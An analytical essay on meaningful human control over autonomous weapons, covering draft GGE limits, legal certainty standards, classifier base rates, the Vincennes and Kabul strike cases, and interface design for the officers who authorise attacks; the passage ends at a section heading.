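Tim McFarland, in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks* (2022), describes the authoriser's legal task as managing risk. Someone who fires a gun by hand must operate it in a certain way, whereas someone who uses an autonomous weapon must watch for and respond to developments that make a breach of the law unacceptably likely. Nobody can do that in version A after launch, so the officer must allow for such developments beforehand by limiting what the munition may do.

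The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 sets limits on target types, duration, area, engagements and changes to mission parameters, and these limits guard against different dangers.

Article 36 notes that limiting the types of target can exclude civilian vehicles that resemble military ones. For example, a munition that attacks only vehicles with the shape of a launcher and an active radar will hit fewer cranes, but it will also miss launchers whose radar is off.

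Limits on duration and area complement each other. A shorter flight gives civilians less time to arrive, and a smaller area gives staff fewer places to study. An officer might learn a good deal about a closed stretch of road from one reconnaissance flight, but much less about 25 square kilometres of villages. A timer that destroys the munition after an hour does not make it any safer just before the hour ends, which is one reason to heed Article 36's warning against treating such mechanisms as a solution in themselves.

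Capping the number of engagements limits the damage a weapon can do by repeating an error. Suppose a munition mistakes a crane for a launcher on a building site with four cranes. With one charge it destroys one crane, but with four it may destroy them all before anyone knows about the first. McFarland lists this kind of "runaway failure" among the risks of autonomous weapons.

The rule on mission parameters keeps the other limits meaningful. Without it, a munition that found nothing could extend its search into the next valley and attack there, or learn in flight that lorries often accompany launchers and start attacking lorries, and nobody would have authorised either attack. But a threshold such as "significantly" leaves room to argue about which changes count. On September 3, 2026, the chair told delegates that he now used "material" throughout the text because words like "substantially"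 were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to another United Nations transcript.

Türkiye's reading of the rule would allow autonomous navigation and self-protection within the authorised limits. A detour around a storm is harmless if the munition stays inside its area. Self-protection is more worrying if it includes attacking a radar that has started to track the munition, because that may add a target nobody considered.

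Armed forces have good reasons to resist tight limits. An enemy that learns a munition flies for an hour can hide its launchers until the hour has passed. A ship whose gun is authorised for only four engagements could be sunk by a fifth missile. According to the United Nations record, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

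The ship example shows that limits should depend on the danger to civilians. Over open water, a commander could leave the number of engagements unlimited and instead restrict the gun's directions of fire and its time in automatic mode. If an enemy waits out a munition's flight, the commander can renew the authorisation and send another munition after someone has checked the area again. In the model, checking the road every 15 minutes and launching only when it was clear would keep the chance of an unnoticed arrival before a strike to at most 39%, compared with 86% at the end of an hour without another check. This uses more munitions and reconnaissance, and it may be impractical deep in enemy territory. But if nobody can check a populated area again, that is a reason to shorten the flight. Russia's argument about reducing harm also needs qualifying, because a munition that recognises launchers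 perfectly can still kill the people in a bus beside one.

Another objection is that existing law already tolerates weapons that nobody supervises. McFarland mentions missiles that cannot be guided in flight and mines left in place for considerable periods. China told the GGE that weapons activated passively date to the First World War. These examples show that the law has no general requirement of constant supervision, but not that states can do without limits. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, on naval mines, forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them.

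### People, and objects that are military by nature

The ICRC considers such limits insufficient. Its proposed ban on targeting people would cover any weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, and any target profile that represents people. It repeated its call for the ban after the Review Conference in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

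Version A would satisfy this rule because its munition searches for air-defence vehicles, even though its strikes may kill their crews. The distinction matters because a vehicle's shape is fairly good evidence that it is a military object, while a person's shape is poor evidence of whether the law allows an attack on them. A soldier who is wounded or wants to surrender is no longer a lawful target. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser quoted in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), worries that autonomous weapons cannot recognise the contextual signs of this as a human would. A time limit offers little protection, because an approval to attack "enemy soldiers" can become invalid in the second it takes someone to raise their hands.

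The ICRC also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary. The Holy See wants to go further and ban autonomous weapons whose use can be expected to cause any incidental loss of civilian life, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session. Such a ban would remove the balancing that proportionality allows. Version A could then operate over an empty desert but not over a town, however valuable the target.

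The main military objection to a ban on targeting people is that enemy infantry are lawful targets and the alternative may be worse. An army that cannot send autonomous munitions against soldiers in a trench may shell the trench instead, and a shell cannot detect surrender either. The army could still use version B and have a person select each soldier, but not if the enemy jams the radio link. The ban would therefore have military drawbacks, and occasionally humanitarian ones. If weapons could recognise surrender better, the ICRC's case for accepting those drawbacks would be weaker, but the fears about police and criminals would remain.

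The ICRC's other rule, which limits autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, appeared in earlier versions of the GGE text but not in the July 2026 draft. It would exclude objects that become military objectives through their use, purpose or location, such as a civilian lorry carrying ammunition. A correct identification would then stay correct for longer, because a warship is still a warship when its cargo changes, but a munition could still mistake a crane for a launcher.

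The rule applies only to attacks in which the weapon selects the target. If an army mounted its missiles on civilian lorries, autonomous weapons could no longer hunt them, but a person could still pick out one of these lorries and attack it with a guided missile or version B. Commanders could object that this rewards an enemy for hiding, and that other civilian lorries might be in greater danger because they would look like the ones carrying missiles. But the enemy would gain only that a human must examine the lorry before attacking it.

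## What the authoriser must know

An officer who has to examine a lorry before attacking it needs to know about more than the lorry. Suppose the munition in version B reports a match on a road outside a town. To give a sensible answer, the officer needs four kinds of knowledge:

- **The target's status:** whether the vehicle is a military objective, what the evidence for this is, and how old that evidence is.
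- **The surroundings:** who and what is within reach of the explosion, and so how much civilian harm to expect.
- **The weapon:** which other objects fit the target profile, in what conditions the software fails, and how far the blast and fragments travel.
- **The military reason:** what destroying this vehicle would achieve now.

Gaps in what an officer knows and in what an officer can see lead to different mistakes. An officer who has never heard about the truck-mounted cranes may approve a strike on one. An officer who knows the weapon thoroughly but cannot see the road may approve a strike that kills the children in a passing bus.

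The authoriser must know the military reason for an attack, which is easy to overlook because a real launcher looks like reason enough. If the launcher's crew have fired their last missile and abandoned it, an officer who does not know this will weigh the lives of passers-by against an advantage that no longer exists. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) gives the similar example of an attack on enemy communications, which gains less if the enemy has a back-up system.

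In version A the officer must forecast the same things before launch, for the whole area and the whole hour. Article 36 (2016) adds that the commander's own intentions may change after an attack has begun. For example, a munition launched at 14:00 would still be searching for launchers if the two sides agreed a ceasefire at 14:30.

### Adequate, sufficient or full knowledge

Three well-known lists describe roughly what the authoriser must know, but they set different standards. Article 36 asked for "adequate" information in its 2013 list. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) asked in 2014 for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", a phrase that Sharkey repeated in his guidelines. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, asked for enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful.

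| Knowledge | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre | ICRAC, as restated by Sharkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's status | Why anyone or anything suggested this object | Enough to judge whether the attack is lawful | Enough to deliberate on what the target is |
| Surroundings | Adequate context on the target area | Enough to judge whether the attack is lawful | Full awareness, including changes since planning |
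| Weapon | Its immediate and longer-term effects; the 2016 paper adds its target profiles | How it behaves and where its limits lie, from testing and training | Likely incidental and possible accidental effects |
| Military reason | The mission's objectives | Not listed separately | Whether the attack is necessary and appropriate |

Horowitz and Scharre object to the word "full". They write that since at least the catapult, people have used weapons without a perfect, live picture of the target area. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. In their view, a standard that soldiers have rarely or never met cannot help show what is new about autonomous weapons.

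The objection to the word "full" is right, since nobody has full awareness of a battlefield. But ICRAC also asks that the person be able to notice changes since planning, which is a more modest and useful demand. The officer does not need to know everything about the road to call off a strike when a bus stops there.

Horowitz and Scharre's standard gives the officer little guidance until someone says how much knowledge the law requires. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that Article 36's information requirement adds nothing because the law already contains it. She is largely right about the target area and the weapon's effects. But Article 57 does not mention why software proposed an object as a target, a question that hardly arose in 1977. A list of required information at least reminds people to ask it.

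### The reasonable commander

The legal test is what a reasonable commander in the same circumstances would have concluded and what they would have done to find out more. The law does not set a fixed amount of knowledge that the authoriser must have.

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target. What is feasible depends on circumstances such as the time available and the danger to the attacker's own forces, so a crew under fire may check less than staff who have a week. If a reconnaissance drone is free and the suspected launcher has not moved since morning, it would be hard to argue that a second look was not feasible.

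Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt whether that person is one. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, for military action, attackers must presume that the enemy is not.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, and for years its Law of War Manual denied that any such presumption existed. The old text, which Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts quote in a critique for Articles of War, said a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows. The Department of Defense reversed its position in 2023 and added a subsection on feasible ways to verify targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the law professor Michael Schmitt welcomed the change but conceded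 that the word "presumption" might make troops too cautious.

Courts judge an attacker on the information available at the time of the attack. This is often called the Rendulic rule, after the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose army retreated from Finland into northern Norway in late 1944. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, so he had his troops destroy the housing, roads and ports of the province of Finnmark. Extreme cold and short days made it almost impossible to check from the air whether the Soviet forces were following, and they did not follow as he had expected.

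*The Hostages Trial* (United Nations War Crimes Commission, 1949) reproduces the judgment of the American tribunal at Nuremberg that tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose charges included the destruction of Finnmark in Norway. The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction might well have been unnecessary, but they acquitted him on this charge because they had to judge "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". Historians have since used newly discovered documents to question whether he really thought such complete destruction necessary.

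The same judgment held that a general in charge of occupied territory must ask for more information if the reports he receives are incomplete, and that he cannot use his failure to ask as a defence. Without that duty, the ruling would seem to reward ignorance. The duty came with governing a territory, so it does not automatically apply to an officer approving a single strike, but the duty to verify has a similar effect. Suppose the munition's test report contains a warning about truck-mounted cranes, and the officer has time to read it but does not. A strike on a crane will have looked right to the officer at the time, but a reasonable officer would have read the report.

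### How certain an attacker must be

According to Lawfare, nobody now argues that even the slightest doubt forbids an attack, and the dispute is over how much doubt is too much. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". American rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, and a 2013 policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty". Such policies can be stricter than the law.

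Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* points out that an attacker may be unsure whether a particular commander is in a group of fighters, yet sure that everyone in the group is a lawful target. Uncertainty about the commander's presence does not by itself make an attack on the group unlawful.

Scholars have proposed several ways to set the standard. Geoffrey Corn borrows from American law on police searches, where a more intrusive search needs stronger evidence. He would accept fairly weak evidence for an attack on what appears to be enemy military equipment, but require stronger evidence for a normally civilian object and stronger still for a civilian suspected of taking part in the fighting. Adil Haque requires, for any attack, a reasonable belief that the target is lawful, based on evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence against it. Above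 that minimum, he requires more certainty as the target's military value falls, because he thinks mistakenly killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one.

Schmitt and Schauss reject a fixed threshold. They would allow an attack if the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, exceeds the weight of the harm from a mistaken attack, multiplied by the chance of causing it. The attack must also comply with the separate rules on proportionality and precautions.

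A simplified version shows what this implies. Suppose the weapon always destroys what it strikes, and destroying a real target always achieves the intended effect. Let *p* be the chance that the object is a real target, *V* the value of destroying a real one and *H* the weight of the harm if the object turns out to be civilian. The attack passes if

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which means *p* > *H* / (*V* + *H*)

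If a mistake counts as much as a success, the attacker must be more than 50% sure that the target is military. If a mistake counts three times as much, the attacker must be more than 75% sure. But if a success counts nine times as much as a mistake, anything above 10% is enough, and the attacker could strike an object that is almost 90% likely to be civilian.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically and accept that mere speculation can never justify an attack, but the formula sets no minimum level of certainty. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe that person is a combatant. A belief with a 10% chance of being true hardly seems reasonable. Haque's approach fits this ruling better because it always requires at least a reasonable belief, however valuable the target.

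### Why "95% accurate" is not enough

Suppose the manufacturer tells the officer that the munition's classifier, the software that compares vehicles with the target profile, is "95% accurate". The search area contains 200 vehicles, and 10 of them are real targets. The classifier flags 95% of the targets but also wrongly flags 3% of the other vehicles. On average, this gives:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
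- False alerts: 190 × 0.03 = 5.7
- Share of alerts that are real targets: 9.5 / (9.5 + 5.7) = 62.5%, or about 63%

More than a third of the flagged vehicles are not targets. The manufacturer's 95% is the chance that the software will flag a target. The officer needs to know the chance that a flagged vehicle is a target, which is much lower because other vehicles outnumber targets by 19 to 1, and even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts.

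The same software gives very different results in other places:

| Real targets among 200 vehicles | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 3 | 97% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5.7 | 63% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 24% |

The officer therefore needs to know how often the software wrongly flags vehicles like the ones in this area, and roughly what share of the vehicles are real targets. The "95%" figure includes neither. The share of real targets has to come from intelligence, and the enemy can change it. If the enemy withdraws most of its launchers overnight, a larger share of the next day's alerts will be false, even though the software is the same.

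"Accurate" could also mean the share of all vehicles that the software classifies correctly. This classifier would score 97%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 95%. Or the screen might show "95%" beside a particular vehicle as the software's confidence that it is a target. That is closer to what the officer wants, but only if about 95 in 100 vehicles with that score were targets in tests under similar conditions. Trabucco notes that the operator might respond differently if the screen stressed the 5% chance of a mistake, which is a question of how to display the evidence.

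In version A, which has four charges, an average of 1.5 of the four strikes would hit the wrong vehicle. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four hit real targets is about 15%.

Under the British manual, a more than one-in-three chance that a vehicle is the wrong one seems to amount to substantial doubt. The simplified formula would still allow the strike unless a mistake counted at least 1.7 times as much as a success. Under either approach, a reasonable commander would look for better evidence if there was time. Suppose a reconnaissance drone confirms 90% of the real targets among the flagged vehicles and wrongly confirms 10% of the others. If the drone's mistakes are independent of the classifier's, about 94% of the vehicles that pass both checks would be real targets. The extra check would miss about one real target.

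### Knowing why, or knowing how often

Even a complete set of error rates does not explain why the software flags a vehicle. One program recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and someone who knew only its good record could not have predicted when it would fail. McFarland lists among the risks of autonomous weapons the tendency of automated systems to fail on problems their developers did not prepare them for. An enemy will try to create such problems. An officer who knows only the test results may not notice when a change in conditions makes those results irrelevant.

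People sensibly rely on many things they cannot explain. A handler trusts a mine-detection dog because it has found mines in trials, without knowing exactly which smells it responds to. Horowitz and Scharre think trained operators can have effective control even over a missile that nobody can recall after launch, provided they understand its limits and how it will behave in certain environments. An explanation of a complicated classifier that is simple enough for a busy officer may also be wrong, and may make the officer too confident.

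*Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020) accepts that the behaviour of systems that keep learning is hard to predict or explain. It still argues that human control may be unnecessary for compliance with the law, or may even hinder it, and looks for other safeguards.

Tested reliability seems the better basis for the authoriser's decision, as long as it is more than a single average. The authoriser needs error rates from similar terrain, weather and traffic, a list of objects the software is known to confuse with targets, and a statement of which conditions are untested. Engineers and testers do need to look for the causes of the software's behaviour, because these help them decide what to test. If they find that the classifier recognises launchers partly by their camouflage netting, it is enough to warn the authoriser that the weapon may attack farm machinery under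 nets.

A reason for an individual match is useful in version B if the officer can check it. With a reason such as "long tube on the back of a lorry", the officer knows where to look and may see that the tube is a drainpipe. In version A nobody can check the reason, so more depends on the tests. If the software continues to learn after testing, the results describe the weapon as it was before those changes, and somebody must test it again before an officer can rely on the results.

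The GGE's final text, which dropped the requirement that weapons be explainable, is compatible with this division of work between engineers and officers.

### The F-16 pilot and the organisation

Pilots and gunners already attack without much of this knowledge. The F-16 pilot could not see the compound, and Ekelhof writes that a pilot sent against a target that turns up during the flight may not even know what type it is. If these pilots act lawfully, it may seem unreasonable to expect more of an officer who approves a munition's strikes.

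Ekelhof's answer, that control is spread across the organisation, works for the F-16 strike. Other people hold all four kinds of knowledge about the compound, and the commander who approves the strike can combine that knowledge. Horowitz and Scharre likewise accept that people may rely on one another's decisions, though not blindly, and that each answers for their own part.

Trabucco extends this idea to the people who design weapons and plan campaigns. She imagines a drone that finds an enemy vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. While the operator is deliberating, the drone attacks and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only about the operator's control, because a planner had earlier authorised the drone to strike in remote areas. That planner needed to know how close the houses were and what the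 drone would do if the operator did not respond in time.

This is a good reply to the claim that one person must know everything. But an organisation can only share knowledge that somebody has, and in version A nobody has studied the vehicle the munition will find.

The knowledge must also reach the person who decides. Article 36 accepts that many people and machines may gather it, but says it must at some point be brought together so that someone can make an informed judgement. Otherwise a planned strike can kill civilians, as one did in the first hours of the 2026 war with Iran, when a missile hit a primary school in the south of the country. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) gives a reported death toll of more than 150 civilians, mostly children, and calls for a war-crimes investigation.

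The Iranian military had once occupied the building. According to RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, unnamed defence officials said the US government had intelligence that the building had since become a school, but that this intelligence never reached the people who planned the strike. If they are right, the planners were working from an outdated description that lacked the decisive fact about the target's status.

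Staff must tell the commander how strong their evidence is, as well as what they have concluded. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable decision depends on weighing the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment. If staff described a target as a "military compound, last confirmed four years ago" instead of just a "military compound", the commander would know to ask whether the military still uses it.

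These questions will matter more if people join the process later. The US military's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But someone who starts monitoring after the software has acted has little time to gather facts, so the people who set up the mission must gather them beforehand.

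RecentlyHeard reports that the Pentagon cut the staff working on civilian casualties by about 90%, though it has considered restoring up to half of the lost posts. Its civilian-protection centre scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The cuts make it harder for a commander to find out what a building is used for now, and easier to rely on an old file, though they may have had nothing to do with the strike on the school.

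## What the authoriser must be shown

An officer may know that the target profile confuses truck-mounted cranes with missile launchers and still approve a strike on a crane, because the image on the screen is too blurred to tell them apart. Puscas (2022) notes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, that an operator can perceive a distant weapon only through the interface, the screens and controls that connect the two. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for "understandable" interfaces but did not list what they should display.

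### What lies behind a label

Suppose version B reports its match on the road outside the town, and the officer's screen shows a box around a vehicle labelled "launcher, 91%". The officer cannot check that conclusion without seeing the evidence it is based on.

Above all, the officer needs the sensor evidence itself, with a clear image of the vehicle and enough of the scene around it. Sharkey warns that people quickly build a story from fragments, so someone who sees men loading rakes onto a truck may mistake the rakes for rifles. A label makes such mistakes more likely because it supplies the story in advance. A wider view can correct them. In another of Sharkey's examples, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until the observer looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats.

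The officer also needs the source and age of each item. The image may be three seconds old, the report of launchers in the district two days old and the map of houses a year old, but on a screen that merges them they look equally current. Knowing the sources also lets the officer see when two items come from the same camera and so do not confirm each other.

The screen should show how many out of 100 vehicles scored "91%" on similar roads turned out to be launchers, adjusted for how rare launchers are in this area, rather than the score alone.

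Software that searches for launchers looks for features that match one. The officer should also see evidence against the match, such as that the vehicle has no active radar or looks almost as much like a crane. Otherwise they have to think of the innocent explanation unaided, while looking at a box that marks the vehicle as a likely launcher.

A profile of a launcher contains nothing about bystanders, so the weapon needs some other way to detect them. The screen must also distinguish an area where no people were found from one that has not been searched. A camera cannot see through a roof or thick leaves, so a courtyard that looks empty may have people hidden from view.

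### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards his ship. Investigators could compare what the crew reported with the sensor data that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes of the flight almost second by second.

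People, not Aegis, identified types of aircraft, and in this case they began with a single radio reply. Aircraft carry transponders that answer with codes, and the crew associated one military code with Iranian F-14s. The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner on his equipment as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. But for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew towards the ship, the equipment stayed set to receive replies from the airport's distance. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

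The sailor announced an F-14, and a colleague added "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large screen that the senior officers used. The ship's main system only ever held a type of code that airliners use, though military aircraft can use it too. From then on, anyone who looked at the large screen saw the label but not the one doubtful reply it was based on.

The large screens could not show altitude, so someone had to select the aircraft and read a small text display on a console. Those displays showed the airliner climbing steadily, and it was at almost 13,000 feet when the first missile left the ship. But in the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a sailor reported that it was descending. Three others supported him, although it is unclear whether they had concluded this independently. Rogers's adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the display in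 front of him. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only after the missile had hit it.

The investigators suggested that the sailor had confused distance with altitude, or that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says instead that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet, which was descending, and that Rogers asked about the old number. The 1988 investigation had concluded that no such crossover of tracks occurred. If the later account is right, Rogers received an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft, and a screen that highlighted that aircraft might have exposed the error.

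Other details misled Rogers. The screen showed the civilian air corridor as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. The airliner was a little over three miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but Rogers counted its position against it because earlier airliners had kept to the middle. The radar could not show the aircraft's size. The crew treated the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility, but they could not know whether he had heard their warnings, and the investigators thought he was probably not listening to the frequency they used.

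Some evidence against the identification also never reached Rogers. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had watched the aircraft climb and judged it to be an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that the Vincennes had better information, so he kept his assessment to himself.

Senior officers disagreed about how much a better display would have helped. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the correct altitude would probably not have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings during a battle. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system.

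Crowe may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway, but even he wanted the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. The investigators also asked for transponder equipment that would automatically follow the selected aircraft. Both changes would show the person deciding the facts most likely to stop a mistaken attack.

### The Kabul drone strike

Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The team behind the American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, had about eight hours and live video, yet killed ten civilians, including seven children.

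Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), a US Central Command press briefing transcript, describes what the team saw. Intelligence suggested that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. One stopped at a compound the team linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and the team followed the car with drones. Men carried bags and loaded the boot with items the team took for explosives.

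The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that a bag the team thought contained explosives was a computer bag.

The video was accurate, but the team misread it. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, traced the failure to the link between the intelligence and that particular house and car. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), he also said the same intelligence could have supported an innocent explanation. The team had received more than 60 reports over 36 hours, some of which conflicted. A list of the observations that fitted an aid worker's day as well as a bomber's would have shown how little of the evidence distinguished the two.

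The team also misjudged who was in the courtyard. It reported two men, one inside the car and one beside it. CBS News reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child, but nobody noticed at the time. When analysts replayed the footage after reports of civilian casualties, they found partly hidden figures moving in the compound. One witness learned about 25 minutes after the strike that civilians had been "masked in the courtyard", according to investigation records described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. CIA analysts had reportedly seen signs of children before the missile hit, but they sat apart from the strike team and their warning arrived too late, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

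A display can briefly show the decisive fact without anyone noticing it. Software that marks every moving person, or a replay of the last few minutes before the launch, might have drawn attention to the child. Neither would have revealed people completely hidden by the walls. To keep the team from mistaking a blocked view for an empty yard, the screen would have had to mark the parts of the courtyard that were out of sight. The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated the strike in 2022 but classified the result, and it is not publicly known exactly what each member of the team had on screen.

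### Experiments on explanations and confidence figures

Neither case involved software that explained its choice of target or gave a confidence figure. Experiments are less encouraging than many people hope about whether these additions would help an officer reject a wrong match. However, most of the experiments tested members of the public on everyday tasks, where nobody's life depended on the answer.

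In an older study, Mary Cummings tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Sharkey reports that operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation were significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw an explanation, sources or both. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers if they saw sources, or if the explanation contradicted itself. Both gave them a way to notice an error, which a fluent explanation did not.

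*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted wrong advice less often when an explanation made a hard maze easier to check, but explanations did little when checking them took as much work as solving the maze. By that standard, the explanation "long tube on the back of a lorry" would help an officer decide whether to authorise an attack, but a list of 40 numerical features would not.

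Confidence figures help in a more limited way. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict, with advice from a model, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Those who saw the model's confidence for each case were better at judging when to trust it, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people may also need to know something the model does not. A low figure can make an officer hesitate, but the officer still needs an independent view of the vehicle to tell whether it is a crane.

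### When more evidence makes the decision worse

Showing the officer everything may not be safest, because the first items may no longer be true by the time the officer reads the last. If the screen holds 12 items and each takes five seconds to read, the officer needs a minute to read them all. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 670 metres in that time.

Extra detail can also hide a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats with help from a model. Those shown how the model calculated each price were worse than those shown only the result at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Puscas similarly worries that dashboards explaining an AI system's reasoning complicate the interface and can weaken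 the control they are meant to support.

More evidence can also make people overconfident, especially if the items are not independent. Suppose an officer thinks a vehicle is equally likely to be a launcher or a crane. Three items then appear, each three times as likely to turn up for a launcher as for a crane. If they are independent, the odds that it is a launcher become 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3), or about 96%. If all three derive from one image, they count only once, and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. The officer cannot tell these situations apart unless the screen shows where each item came from. The sailors who agreed that the airliner was descending, and the dozens of reports in Kabul, may have created false confidence in this way.

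Designers should show the officer more than a bare label, but only items that could change the officer's decision. Anything that could turn an approval into a refusal belongs on the first screen, because an officer may never open a second one. Flight 655's altitude was available on the consoles throughout, but the key decision-makers did not look at it.

### A minimum display for version B

For the vehicle on the road outside the town, the first screen might contain the following:

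| Item | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | A live close-up, with a control that removes the software's box and label |
| Surroundings | A live view of everything within reach of the blast and fragments, and a replay of the last two minutes |
| Reason for the match | "Long tube on the back of a lorry" |
| Evidence against | "No radar signal. Also resembles a truck-mounted crane" |
| Confidence | "About 63 in 100 vehicles flagged in conditions like these are launchers" |
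| Sources and ages | "Camera: 2 seconds. Report of launchers in this district: 31 hours. Map of buildings: 5 months" |
| People | "Two people beside the vehicle. One moving shape, unidentified. School 150 metres away" |
| Not visible | Shading over roofs, trees and anything else the camera cannot see through |
| Purpose | "Launch approved 38 minutes ago to protect aircraft due at 15:00. No change to orders" |

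The officer would start with the close-up and could look for a crane's hook at the end of the tube. The replay might show children walking behind the lorry a minute earlier. If the shading covers a bus shelter beside the road, the officer knows to ask for another angle before answering. The test results and the full intelligence reports can stay hidden until the officer presses a button, because the officer should have studied them before the launch.

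The main practical objection to showing the officer live video is that the radio link may not be able to carry it. Video needs far more data than a label and a set of coordinates, and an enemy may jam the link. The munition could send a few time-stamped still images instead. These would be worse than video, since a still image may miss a child who walks into view a second later, but they would still let the officer examine the vehicle.

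If the link can carry only the label, the officer has nothing to judge and should refuse. A commander who expects such a link should not count on approvals during the flight. The mission would in effect be version A, and the commander would have to justify it by what people knew before launch.

An armed force can test whether the display works before anyone relies on it. Trainers could replay recorded searches that include cranes, hidden bystanders and real launchers, and have some officers use the display while others see only the box and the percentage. They would need to count both the wrong targets and the real launchers that each group refused, since officers could avoid every wrong target by refusing every attack.

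## Whether the authoriser really decides

Even with a good display, an officer in version B could approve every vehicle the munition reports. Most of the vehicles may be launchers, so many of the approvals would be right, but the officer is deciding in name only if he or she would also have approved a crane.

Two rates measure whether an officer is really deciding. The catch rate is the share of wrong targets the officer refuses, and the false-refusal rate is the share of right targets the officer refuses. If the two rates are equal, the officer's answers do not depend on whether a target is right or wrong. That is true of an officer who approves everything (0% and 0%) and of one who tosses a coin (50% and 50%). An officer who refuses 80% of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones is deciding.

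### Why people approve without deciding

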